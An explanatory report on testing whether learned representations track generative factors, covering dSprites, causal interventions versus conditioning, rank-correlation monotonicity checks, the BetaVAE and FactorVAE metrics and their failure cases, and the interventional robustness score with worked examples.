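# Testing whether a learned representation tracks generative factors: interventions and monotonicity checks

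## Generative factors, learned units and interventions

In representation learning, a branch of machine learning, a model turns a raw observation, such as an image, into a short list of numbers that other programs or people can use more easily. The list is a learned representation, and each number in it is a unit. Researchers often want the units to match the quantities that produced the observation, so that one unit gives the size of a drawn object and another its horizontal position. Ordinary training does not guarantee such a match. An experimenter who knows the quantities behind the data and can set them can look for a match directly by changing one quantity, holding the others fixed, and recording which units change.

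Generative factors are the quantities from which the data are generated. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe the usual assumption as a two-step process in which the factors take their values and those values then give rise to the observation. G_1, …, G_n denote the factors, X the observation and M_1, …, M_k the units, where n and k may differ. The encoder is the part of the model that computes the units from the observation. In much of this literature it belongs to a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses an image into a probability distribution over a few numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Researchers usually take the mean of that distribution as the representation, so the same image always yields the same representation. The chain therefore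 runs from G to X to M, and a change in a factor can affect a unit only through the image.

Locatello and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to test the match instead of trusting the training. They proved that when there are two or more independent factors, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every coordinate without changing the distribution of the images. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot distinguish a representation that separates the factors from one that mixes them. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and that good models apparently could not be identified without labels for the true factors.

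### dSprites: a complete grid of factors

The standard testing ground is a set of small black-and-white pictures that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, generated by computer. Each picture measures 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape. Five factors vary:

| Factor | Levels | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | square, ellipse, heart |
| Scale | 6 | 0.5 to 1, in equal steps |
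| Orientation | 40 | 0 to 2π |
| Position X | 32 | 0 to 1 |
| Position Y | 32 | 0 to 1 |

The dataset's description lists colour as a sixth factor, but colour is always white. The dataset holds 737,280 pictures, one for each of the 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 combinations.

This completeness lets an experimenter set any factor at will. For example, an experimenter who has a picture of a heart at scale 0.5 can look up the same heart at scale 0.8, with its angle and position unchanged. Matthey and colleagues stored the pictures in a fixed order, so the five factor values determine each picture's place in the file. One step in position Y moves one place along the file, one step in position X moves 32 places, and one step in scale moves 40,960. They also added no noise, so the factors determine every pixel. If the dataset lacked large hearts near the left edge, for example, the lookup would fail for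 those settings and the experimenter would have to use statistical correction instead.

Each added factor multiplies the size of a complete grid. One more factor with ten levels would raise the count to more than seven million pictures. Complete grids therefore exist mainly for simple synthetic scenes, and data from other sources usually contain some combinations far more often than others.

### Structural causal models and the do-operation

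Uneven data make it necessary to say precisely what "setting" a factor means. The usual tool is the structural causal model, a list of variables with a rule for each one. In the notation of Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, each rule has the form

X_i ← f_i(Pa_i, N_i)

where Pa_i stands for the direct causes of X_i (its "parents") and N_i is random noise. One can draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrow in the rule matters too: it assigns a value to the left-hand side and, unlike an equation, does not work backwards.

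An intervention, written do(X_i = x), replaces the rule for X_i with the constant x and leaves all other rules unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as surgery on the model, which removes every arrow pointing into X_i from the graph. Before the intervention, the joint distribution is a product with one term p(X_j | Pa_j) for each variable X_j. The intervention removes the term for X_i and sets X_i to x in the remaining terms.

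Conditioning on X_i = x, written p(· | X_i = x), differs from intervening because it leaves the model unchanged and selects the cases in which X_i equals x. According to *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025), a conditional average describes the members of a population that came to have the value x through natural processes, while an interventional average describes the whole population after someone has set the value to x for every member.

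The two can disagree when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) calls confounding the major obstacle to drawing causal conclusions from data. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a robot learns from 3D-printed objects. The printer can produce certain shapes only in certain colours, so colour and shape are correlated in the robot's data. If a researcher selects the red objects and finds that a unit takes unusual values on them, the cause may be the colour or the shape that red objects tend to have.

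### Two things called "disentangled"

The literature applies the word "disentangled" both to factors and to units, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

Factors are disentangled when they do not cause one another. Suter and colleagues express this as p(G_i | do(G_j = g)) = p(G_i) for every pair of different factors, which means that forcing G_j to a value g does not change the distribution of G_i. Disentangled factors may still be correlated. The printer makes the colour and shape of the printed objects correlated, but repainting an object does not change its shape. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the temperature and colour of a piece of metal are not disentangled, because heating the metal changes its colour.

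A representation is disentangled when each unit depends on at most one factor. More exactly, each unit M_j has some factor G_i such that, while G_i is held fixed, intervening on all the other factors does not change M_j. Disentanglement in this sense is a property of the encoder's output. The factors of dSprites are disentangled by construction, but an encoder could still compute an entangled unit, such as the sum of position X and position Y.

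The tests reveal little about the units unless the factors are disentangled. If an experimenter heats the metal and its colour changes, a unit that depends only on colour will change too, and will appear to respond to temperature. Marconato and colleagues found that none of the existing metrics suited factors that affect each other, so the experimenter has to defend on other grounds the assumption that the factors are separate.

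### Conditioning against intervening: colour and size

A small example shows how far a conditional average can mislead even when the factors are disentangled and the unit is faultless. Let colour (G_1) and size (G_2) each take the values 0 and 1. Each value occurs in half the images, and colour and size agree in 90% of them. A causal model that produces such data is:

- C ← the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1
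- G_1 ← C, switched to the other value with probability of about 0.053
- G_2 ← C, switched independently with the same probability
- X ← an image with colour G_1 and size G_2
- M ← the size of the object in X

The coin C is the confounder. The unit M equals the size and ignores colour. For 100 typical images, the counts and averages of M are as follows.

| Colour | Images of size 0 | Images of size 1 | Mean of M among images of this colour | Mean of M when colour is set to this value |
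|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Interventions correctly attribute the unit's whole response to size, whereas someone who compares the conditional averages sees a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 between the colours and may well conclude that the unit encodes colour. The intervention do(G_1 = 1) replaces the second rule with G_1 ← 1 and leaves the coin and the rule for size unchanged. Half the objects still have size 1, so the mean of M is 0.5. The mean is also 0.5 under do(G_1 = 0), but intervening on size moves it from 0 to 1.

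One can recover the interventional average from the uneven data, provided that every combination occurs. Suter and colleagues show that for disentangled factors it is enough to average over the other factors in their overall proportions:

E[M | do(G_1 = 1)] = Σ_s E[M | G_1 = 1, G_2 = s] × P(G_2 = s) = 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Conditioning uses the same two values of M, 0 and 1, but weights them by their proportions among images of colour 1, which are 0.1 and 0.9. The error comes entirely from these weights. On a complete grid such as dSprites, the two sets of weights are the same because each value of a factor appears equally often with every setting of the others. A plain average over the images with a given factor value therefore equals the interventional average.

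The correction breaks down as the correlation becomes perfect. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through this limiting case with two variables that both copy a common cause U, which equals 1 with probability p. If the first variable is observed to be 1, the second is certain to be 1, but if someone sets the first to 1, the second is 1 only with probability p. If colour and size agreed in every image, the data would contain no object of colour 1 and size 0, and the formula above would require averaging over images that do not exist. A unit that copies colour and a unit that copies size would also give identical outputs on the entire dataset, so distinguishing them would require new images in which colour and size differ.

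### Sweeps and response curves

A sweep sets one factor to each of its levels in turn while the other factors stay fixed. In dSprites, a sweep of scale consists of six pictures of the same shape at the same angle and position, each at a different size. There are 122,880 sweeps of scale, one for each combination of values of the other four factors.

The response curve of a unit M_j to a factor G_i is the unit's mean value at each level to which the experimenter sets the factor, that is, E[M_j | do(G_i = g)] as a function of g. For scale on dSprites, the curve has six points, each an average over 122,880 pictures. Separate curves for separate settings of another factor are often useful. Suter and colleagues use them to inspect individual units. They find the factor most closely related to the unit and plot the unit's mean against it. They then plot the unit against every other factor, with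 one line for each fixed value of the main factor. If the unit depends only on its main factor, all of those lines are horizontal.

A response is monotonic when its curve only rises or only falls as the factor increases. The curve need not be straight, so it can climb slowly at first and then steeply. Marconato and colleagues motivate the requirement with a person who turns a knob for one factor and watches a display of the units. If a unit goes steadily up as the knob turns, the person can work out what the unit stands for and predict what the next turn will do. If the curve rises and then falls, one value of the unit may correspond to two values of the factor.

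A monotonicity check requires a factor whose levels have an order, as those of scale and position do. Shapes such as hearts and squares have no natural order, and orientation is hard to order because angles wrap around. Experimenters can still test whether a unit responds to these factors, but whether its response rises steadily depends on the order they choose for the levels.

### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

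Measured curves are seldom perfectly monotonic, so it helps to quantify how close they come. Rank correlations do this using only the order of the values, and they range from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

Suppose an experimenter sets a factor to four increasing levels and the unit's mean responses are 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.4. The levels have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and the mean responses have ranks 1, 3, 2, 4.

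Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on the ranks. When no values are tied it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of an item and n is the number of items. Here the differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, their squares sum to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Kendall's coefficient, τ, looks at pairs of items. A pair is concordant if the item with the higher factor level also has the higher response, and discordant if it has the lower one. Without ties,

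τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four levels form six pairs. Only the pair of the second and third levels is discordant, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Spearman's coefficient squares the differences in rank, so it is more sensitive than Kendall's to a single item that lands far from its place. If a unit's responses to four increasing levels of a factor have ranks 2, 3, 4 and 1, the response rises for three levels and then drops to its lowest point. Three pairs are concordant and three are discordant, so Kendall's coefficient is 0, while Spearman's is −0.2. The unit clearly responds to the factor, even though both coefficients are close to zero. A coefficient near zero is therefore evidence against a steady trend, but only weak evidence that the unit doesn't depend on the factor.

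Curvature in a monotonic response does not affect rank correlations. Responses of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 at four evenly spaced levels have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.82 with the levels, but Spearman's and Kendall's rank coefficients both equal 1. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the changes, so responses of 0.5000, 0.5001, 0.5002 and 0.5003 also score 1, although for most purposes such a unit has barely responded. When there are ties, Spearman's coefficient assigns tied values the average of their ranks and is computed directly as the Pearson correlation of the ranks, while the tau-b variant of Kendall's coefficient adjusts the denominator. If the response is perfectly flat, every value is tied and both calculations divide by zero.

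### Two questions for every unit

The tests check whether each unit responds to only one factor and whether that response is monotonic. The interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues addresses the first condition, and the rank coefficients address the second. Marconato and colleagues call a representation aligned when, roughly, its units satisfy both.

Neither answer can stand in for the other. Let x and y be the horizontal and vertical position of a shape, each with evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, and consider four units that an encoder might compute:

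| Unit | Responds to one factor only? | Monotonic response? |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | yes | yes, it rises with x |
| (x − ½)² | yes | no, it falls and then rises |
| x + y | no | yes, it rises with x and with y |
| (x − ½)(y − ½) | no | no, the direction depends on the other factor |

The last unit also shows that an averaged response curve can hide a unit's dependence on a factor. As x increases, the unit's output always rises if y is above ½ and always falls if y is below ½. These changes cancel when averaged over all values of y, so the response curve for x is exactly flat. The curve for y is flat for the same reason. An experimenter who had only these two curves would conclude that the unit responds to neither factor, although it responds to both at almost every position in the picture.

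## Early tests that hold one factor fixed

A unit that computes (x − ½)(y − ½) has a flat averaged response curve because its rises and falls cancel. The two tests that introduced the fixed-factor design avoid this problem by measuring the spread of a unit's outputs. The experimenter holds one factor fixed and draws the others at random. A unit that depends only on the fixed factor then gives the same output for every image, while the outputs of units that depend on other factors vary.

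*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) took pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor and used a linear classifier, which can only weight and add its inputs, to identify the factor that had changed. The later tests instead identify the factor that stayed the same.

### The BetaVAE test

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced the test together with a model, the β-VAE. This is a variational autoencoder with an extra weight, β, that pushes its units towards statistical independence. The test works as follows:

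1. Choose one of the n factors at random, for example scale.
2. Generate L pairs of images. Both images in a pair have the same scale, and all their other factors take random values.
3. Encode the two images and take the absolute difference between their outputs, unit by unit.
4. Average these differences over the L pairs. This gives one number per unit, and the whole list carries the label "scale".
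5. Repeat the procedure many times, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the list. The score is its accuracy on new lists.

The shared value can differ from pair to pair, as *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) points out, so one pair may show two small hearts and the next two large squares.

Suppose M_1 copies position X and M_2 copies position Y, each uniform between 0 and 1. Two independent draws from that range differ by 1/3 on average. Pairs that share X therefore give the list (0, 1/3), and pairs that share Y give (1/3, 0), so the classifier can identify the shared factor just by finding which entry is zero.

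Higgins and colleagues took differences so that the lists would depend less on the particular images drawn. They chose a linear classifier because a more powerful one might untangle mixed units by itself, and the encoder would get credit for the result. They considered checking only that the units are uncorrelated, but rejected this because standard statistical methods can produce independent units that do not line up with the factors.

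### A perfect score with a factor missing

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found that the classifier can reach 100% accuracy when the units capture only n − 1 of the n factors. If the images in the example also vary in orientation, which neither unit encodes, pairs that share orientation give the list (0.33, 0.33). The classifier learns to label any list without a small entry "orientation", and it makes no mistakes.

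Kim and Mnih showed that a β-VAE trained on dSprites could score 100% while ignoring orientation. The test left out shape, and the model used three units for the two positions and scale. *NashAE* (2022) describes a simpler case on a dataset with two factors. Some models learned a single unit that captured one of the factors, and the classifier could still identify the shared factor from whether that unit varied.

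If a representation captures m of n factors cleanly, the best classifier recognises those m and guesses among the rest, so its expected accuracy is (m + 1)/n. Guessing contributes 1/n of that accuracy, which matters most when there are few factors.

Kim and Mnih further objected that the score depends on how one trains the classifier. On a fixed model, the score kept rising with more training steps, and one evaluation took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) identifies the number of pairs, L, as the most significant of these settings. Kim and Mnih also objected that a linear classifier can combine several units, so a factor spread across units may still count as found. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) concludes that a high score therefore does not guarantee interpretable units.

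### The FactorVAE test

Kim and Mnih's replacement shares its name with a model from the same paper, but one can apply the test to any encoder. It replaces the trained classifier with a count of votes:

1. Estimate each unit's variance over the whole dataset, and discard units that barely vary.
2. Choose a factor and a value for it, and generate a batch of images that all have this value while the other factors vary at random.
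3. Compute each unit's variance within the batch and divide it by the unit's overall variance.
4. Find the unit with the smallest ratio. That unit casts one vote for the fixed factor.
5. Repeat for many batches, and assign each unit to the factor for which it cast the most votes. The score is the share of votes that agree with this assignment.

For example, two units have overall variances of 1.0 and 4.0. With factor A fixed, their variances are 0.02 and 3.9:

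| Unit | Overall variance | Variance with A fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| M_2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.975 |

M_1 has the smaller ratio, so it votes for A. Dividing by overall variance prevents a unit from winning merely because its outputs are small. If all of M_1's outputs were multiplied by 0.1, its overall variance would be 0.01. Fixing a factor B that M_2 follows might reduce M_2's variance from 4.0 to 0.08, which is still larger than 0.01, so without the division M_1 would win that vote too. With the division, M_2 correctly wins because its ratio is 0.02, while M_1's is 1.

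Let V_ji be the number of votes that unit M_j casts for factor G_i. The assignment is then

C(j) = the factor i with the largest V_ji

Suppose 100 batches with A fixed give 95 votes from M_1 and 5 from M_2, while 100 batches with B fixed give 8 from M_1 and 92 from M_2. The rule assigns M_1 to A and M_2 to B, so the score is (95 + 92)/200, or 93.5%. The rule has no training settings to tune, and Kim and Mnih could evaluate a model in a few seconds with 800 votes.

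The count also stops a model from getting credit for a factor it doesn't encode. When the experimenter fixes a factor that no unit encodes, all the ratios are close to 1 and the winning unit is random. That unit is already assigned to another factor, so the vote counts as an error. The three-unit model that scored 100% on four factors would score about 75% here. At the time, Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE models reached a best average of about 0.82 on dSprites, compared with about 0.73 for β-VAE, and neither method captured shape reliably.

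### Intervention-based metrics and what they need

In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) sort the metrics into three families. Predictor-based metrics train a model to predict the factors from the units, and information-based metrics estimate how much information units and factors share. Intervention-based metrics compare the units on subsets of data in which one or more factors stay constant. This last family includes the BetaVAE and FactorVAE tests, which they call Z-diff and Z-min Variance. It also includes the interventional robustness score, which records the largest change in a unit instead of an average.

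The name is accurate only if the experimenter can set the factor. On dSprites, a batch with scale 0.8 and all else random is a sample under do(scale = 0.8). On uneven data, selecting images with a given value only conditions on the factor, so the votes can be wrong. In the earlier example, colour and size agreed in 90% of the images and a unit copied size. That unit's variance is 0.25 overall but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 among images of colour 1. The ratio of 0.36 could be low enough to give the unit votes for colour, whereas under do(colour = 1) the ratio would be 1. Kim and Mnih acknowledged that their test is unsuitable for dependent factors and that some datasets lack the combinations of factor values it needs.

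Carbonneau and colleagues ran all but one of their experiments without training an encoder. They drew 20,000 samples of eight independent factors and used formulas to compute each representation's units from those factors, so they knew exactly how good each representation was.

To test robustness to noise, they set each unit to (1 − α)G_i + α × noise and raised α from 0 to 1. This also tested calibration, meaning that a perfect representation should get the top score and pure noise the bottom one. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/n, which one can subtract before rescaling. Both tests were well calibrated and quite robust to noise. For example, when factor and noise have equal weight and equal variance in the FactorVAE test, fixing the factor halves the unit's variance. The unit's variance ratio is then 0.5, which is still lower than the other units' ratios of about 1, so the test picks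 the right unit. Because of this robustness, a high score does not show that one can read the factor's value accurately from the unit.

Both tests did worse on nonlinearity. The review changed the relation between factor and unit to an increasingly steep tangent curve, which always rises, so every metric should have kept its perfect score. The review marks both tests as failing this requirement and attributes the failure to sorting continuous values into bins. Where the curve is steep, two factor values in the same bin can produce very different outputs, so even a perfect unit varies while its factor is supposedly fixed. dSprites needs no bins because each of its factors has a limited number of exact levels.

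Carbonneau and colleagues advise using intervention-based metrics "with great caution". Besides the binning and the known failures, they object that these metrics need a lot of labelled data. They also object that a poor score is hard to diagnose, because the metrics do not produce a table of which unit goes with which factor.

### Mixed units that pass, clean units that fail

In *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke require a metric to give a high score to every representation that fits the definition of disentanglement and a low score to all others. For these two tests, the definition is that each unit tracks one factor and changes little when the others change. They argue that both tests fail both requirements.

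Both tests fail the first requirement. Under this definition, a representation may leave out several factors as long as the units it has are clean. Neither test can distinguish the omitted factors from one another, so the score drops. If clean units captured two factors out of ten, the BetaVAE test would give about 30% and the FactorVAE test about 20%.

Kim and Mnih faulted the BetaVAE test for giving full marks to a model that ignored orientation, whereas Sepliarskaia and colleagues fault both tests for marking down a model that ignores factors. The two groups disagree about whether a representation must cover every factor. If a test is meant to measure only whether each unit depends on at most one factor, Sepliarskaia and colleagues are right, and missing factors should be scored separately.

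For the second requirement, they give a counterexample to each test. The one for the BetaVAE test has three uniform factors and three units. M_1 copies G_1 half the time and G_2 the other half, M_2 does the same with G_2 and G_3, and M_3 with G_1 and G_3. Every unit mixes two factors, yet the classifier's accuracy was 0.9967. The classifier can identify the shared factor because sharing each one reduces the differences in a different pair of units. Sharing G_1, for example, reduces them in M_1 and M_3 but not in M_2. Carbonneau and colleagues found the same weakness when the BetaVAE test gave a perfect score to eight units that were each the plain average of two factors.

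The counterexample for the FactorVAE test uses three independent factors with normal distributions of variance 1:

- M_1 = 0.5 G_1 + 0.4 G_2 + 0.5 G_3
- M_2 = 0.4 G_1 + 0.5 G_2 + 0.5 G_3
- M_3 = 0.4 G_1 + 0.4 G_2 + 0.6 G_3

All three units depend heavily on all three factors, and M_1 depends on G_3 exactly as much as on G_1. The score is nevertheless 1, and the variance ratios explain why. M_1 has an overall variance of 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.66. Fixing G_1 removes the first term and leaves 0.41, a ratio of 0.62. The other ratios follow in the same way:

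| Fixed factor | Ratio for M_1 | Ratio for M_2 | Ratio for M_3 | Vote comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G_1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 | M_1 |
| G_2 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 | M_2 |
| G_3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.47 | M_3 |

Each factor has a different winning unit, so the votes are unanimous. The rule ignores the size of the ratios, so a winning ratio of 0.62 counts as much as the 0.02 in the first example. An experimenter who printed the ratios next to the score would see the problem, because a clean unit's ratio should be close to 0.

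### The shape of the response plays no part

Neither test uses the order of a factor's levels. Both use only whether images share a value, so relabelling the levels at random would not change the results. Suppose a unit's outputs for the six scales of dSprites, from smallest to largest, are 3, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 4. With scale fixed, the unit is constant, so its variance ratio is 0 and it is selected in every vote for scale, even though the Spearman correlation between scale and output is only 0.37. Likewise, x³ and (x − ½)² both have zero variance when x is fixed, although only x³ is monotonic.

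Carbonneau and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment that encoded each of four angles as two units, its cosine and its sine. The cosine is not monotonic, since it falls and then rises over a full turn, yet both tests gave the representation a score of 1.0. That score is arguably right for an angle, because a single number would have to jump where the circle closes. For size or brightness, someone who wants to read the factor from the unit would need to check the response curve separately.

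### How far the metrics agree

Kim and Mnih compared their test with the BetaVAE test across trained models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.444 and a Kendall correlation of 0.310. They called this fairly high. Ignoring ties, the Kendall correlation means the two tests ranked about 66% of model pairs in the same order, compared with about 50% for unrelated scores.

The 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues, with its more than 12,000 models, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder at six settings each, with 50 random seeds per setting. The seven datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream*, and the Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D image sets. They then computed rank correlations between six metrics:

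- the BetaVAE and FactorVAE tests
- DCI, which measures how much each unit contributes to predicting each factor
- the mutual information gap, which compares the two units that carry the most information about a factor
- SAP, which compares the two units that best predict a factor
- Modularity, which measures whether a unit shares information with only one factor

All the metrics except Modularity correlated with one another, strongly on dSprites and its colour and *Scream* variants but only mildly on the other four datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE tests correlated especially closely with each other, as did DCI and the mutual information gap. Agreement between the BetaVAE and FactorVAE tests is weak evidence that either is right, since they share a design and both can give top scores to units that mix factors.

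In the same study, Locatello and colleagues found that such correlations help little in choosing a model. Settings that did best on one metric matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same metric and dataset with a new seed. This fell to 62.6% with a different metric, and to 54.9% when the dataset was also different.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended the work to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, adding images of a robotic arm. They concluded that the metrics disagree because they define disentanglement differently and estimate the relation between factors and units differently. Carbonneau and colleagues later ranked 36 β-VAE configurations on Cars3D and SmallNORB. Some pairs of metrics agreed only weakly, and others produced partly opposite rankings.

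## The interventional robustness score

The interventional robustness score (IRS) of Suter and colleagues holds one factor fixed and changes the others, as the FactorVAE test does. But it also records how far each unit moves, and it uses the largest movement instead of an average. Suter and colleagues motivate this choice with a robot that grasps objects. The robot needs information about an object's shape and weight but not its colour, so it should rely on units that no change of colour can move very far.

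### A causal model with confounded factors

The score assumes that the data come from a structural causal model with these rules:

- C ← N_C
- G_i ← f_i(Pa_i, N_i) for each factor, where Pa_i contains only confounders from C
- X ← g(G_1, …, G_n, N_X)

The noise terms are mutually independent. C is a list of confounders, which can include a class label or the source of the data. Suter and colleagues assume far fewer confounders than factors. Factors that share a confounder become independent once the confounders are known. No factor appears in another factor's rule, so the factors are disentangled.

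The rule for X does not depend on how often each combination of factors occurs. A red cube looks the same whether red cubes are common or rare in the data. Suitably weighted images from an uneven dataset can therefore show what would happen if someone set the factors by hand.

### From one disagreement to a score

Suppose that the unit M_j is meant to follow the factor G_i. All the other factors are then nuisance factors, which may change but should not move the unit. Let R stand for the nuisance factors taken together. The post-interventional disagreement (PIDA) is the distance that one setting r of the nuisance factors moves the unit while G_i has the value g:

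PIDA(g, r) = | E[M_j | do(G_i = g)] − E[M_j | do(G_i = g, R = r)] |

The left-hand mean is the unit's average output when an experimenter sets G_i to g and lets the nuisance factors vary as they usually do. The right-hand mean is the unit's average output when the experimenter sets G_i to g and every nuisance factor to its value in r.

The next step takes the worst case over all settings of the nuisance factors:

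MPIDA(g) = max_r PIDA(g, r)

Since r specifies all the nuisance factors at once, the maximum covers cases in which several of them change together. The result still depends on g, so Suter and colleagues average it over the values of G_i, in proportion to how often each value occurs:

EMPIDA = Σ_g P(G_i = g) × MPIDA(g)

EMPIDA grows with the scale of the unit. If all of the unit's outputs were ten times as large, EMPIDA would be ten times as large too. The final step removes this dependence by dividing by the furthest that any setting a of all the factors can move the unit from its overall mean:

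IRS = 1 − EMPIDA / max_a | E[M_j] − E[M_j | do(G = a)] |

A score of 1 means the nuisance factors cannot move the unit while G_i stays fixed. A score of 0 means that, averaged over the values of G_i, they can move it as far as all the factors together can.

Each unit has an IRS for each factor. The unit's score is the highest of these, and the factor that gives it is the one the unit mainly captures. The values form a table with a row for each unit and a column for each factor. Suter and colleagues print these tables for all their models, so Carbonneau and colleagues are mistaken about IRS when they object that intervention-based metrics produce no such table.

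The general definition also lets one score several units jointly, such as two that hold the cosine and sine of an angle, by using Euclidean distance in place of the absolute difference. One can also choose a smaller set of nuisance factors. For the grasping robot, shape and weight are held fixed and colour is the only nuisance factor. If the nuisance factor is the source of the data, the score measures how well the units would transfer to a new source. Suter and colleagues suggest setting a minimum robustness and then choosing the most predictive group of units that meets it.

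### A unit that mixes size and colour

Let size and colour each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the unit's output be M = size + 0.5 × colour. The possible outputs are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and their overall mean is 0.75.

| Fixed factor | Mean of M | Outputs as the other factor changes | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| size = 0 | 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| size = 1 | 1.25 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.25 |
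| colour = 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| colour = 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 |

EMPIDA is 0.25 with size fixed and 0.5 with colour fixed. The outputs furthest from the overall mean are 0 and 1.5, each 0.75 away. The unit's IRS is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 0.67 for size and 1 − 0.5/0.75 = 0.33 for colour. Its overall score is the larger of the two, 0.67, so it counts as a size unit.

The two values add up to 1, as they do for any unit that is a weighted sum of independent factors, each with the same evenly spaced values. The unit's IRS for a factor is that factor's absolute weight divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. Here the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the IRS for the factor with weight 1 is 1/1.5 = 0.67. A unit that weights five factors equally scores 0.2 for each.

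Suter and colleagues compare the score to R², the share of a quantity's variance that a regression explains. Variance depends on the squares of the weights, so size accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of this unit's variance. IRS is lower, at 0.67, because it depends on distances, in which small influences count for more.

The score also identifies problem cases from earlier in the report. The unit (x − ½)(y − ½) has a flat averaged response curve for both positions, but its IRS is only about 0.5 for each. With x fixed at the left edge, moving the shape up and down still changes the unit's value, and the score uses the maximum change. The three mixed units that got a perfect FactorVAE score have weights such as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. If their factors took evenly spaced values instead of normally distributed ones, the units would have IRS values of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.43.

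### Estimating the score from uneven data

Often an experimenter cannot produce new images and has to estimate the interventional means from a fixed dataset in which some combinations are rare. The correction used earlier for colour and size then applies, and Suter and colleagues prove that it holds throughout their causal model:

p(x | do(G_i = g)) = Σ_r p(x | G_i = g, R = r) × P(R = r)

For continuous factors, the sum becomes an integral. In causal inference terms, R is a valid adjustment set for the effect of G_i on X. The proof uses the backdoor criterion, which requires an adjustment set to block every path from G_i to X that begins with an arrow into G_i, and to contain nothing that G_i affects.

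If G_i is colour, a path that begins with an arrow into colour runs back to a confounder and then forward through another factor, as in colour ← C → size → X. Holding size fixed blocks this path, so there is no need to measure C. Size is also not an effect of colour, because the factors do not cause each other. This condition would fail for heated metal, whose colour is an effect of its temperature. Holding colour fixed would then hide part of temperature's effect on the image.

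In practice the correction takes the form of a weight for each image. Let S be the factors that the experimenter wants to set and T the remaining ones. An image with the values s and t gets the weight

w = P(T = t) / (N × P(S = s, T = t))

where N is the number of images. The estimate of E[M | do(S = s)] is the sum of w × M over the images in which S equals s. An equivalent form is w = 1 / (N × P(S = s | T = t)), which shows that an image counts for less when its value of S is common among images with the same T.

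In the earlier example, where colour and size agree in 90 of 100 images, the estimate for a unit that copies size under do(colour = 1) uses the 50 images of colour 1:

| Size | Images | Weight of each image | Total weight | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 / (100 × 0.05) = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 45 | 0.5 / (100 × 0.45) ≈ 0.011 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each rare image counts nine times as much as a common one. The weighted mean is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the correct interventional mean.

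The weights also change the final score. For the mixed unit size + 0.5 × colour, the unweighted mean over the images of size 0 is 0.05, because nearly all of them have colour 0. The largest disagreement then rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The same happens at size 1, so without weights the unit's IRS for size would be 1 − 0.45/0.75 = 0.4. With weights it is 0.67, as on the balanced data.

The algorithm for EMPIDA has five steps:

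1. Encode every image once, and count how often each combination of factor values occurs.
2. Sort the images into groups by the value of G_i.
3. Compute each group's weighted mean output.
4. Sort each group into subgroups by the setting of the nuisance factors. Compute the mean output of each subgroup and its distance from the group's mean, and keep the largest distance.
5. Average these largest distances, weighting each group by its share of the images.

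The running time grows in proportion to the number of images. The program sorts the images into groups and subgroups in two passes, using hash tables to find the right group for each image without searching through the others. Each image belongs to exactly one group and one subgroup, so computing the means takes one addition per image at each level.

The procedure is even simpler on a complete grid without noise, because the weights within a group are all equal and each subgroup contains a single image. For the scale factor in dSprites, there are six groups of 122,880 images. The program computes the mean output of each group, finds the image whose output is furthest from that mean, and averages the six distances.

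### Five models and fifty units

Suter and colleagues tested the score on dSprites with five models of ten units each, a plain VAE and four variants that try to separate the factors. The annealed β-VAE lets the units carry more information as training goes on, DIP-VAE pushes the units to be uncorrelated, and FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between units. They took the settings from the original publications without further tuning, so the results describe these particular models and do not rank the methods.

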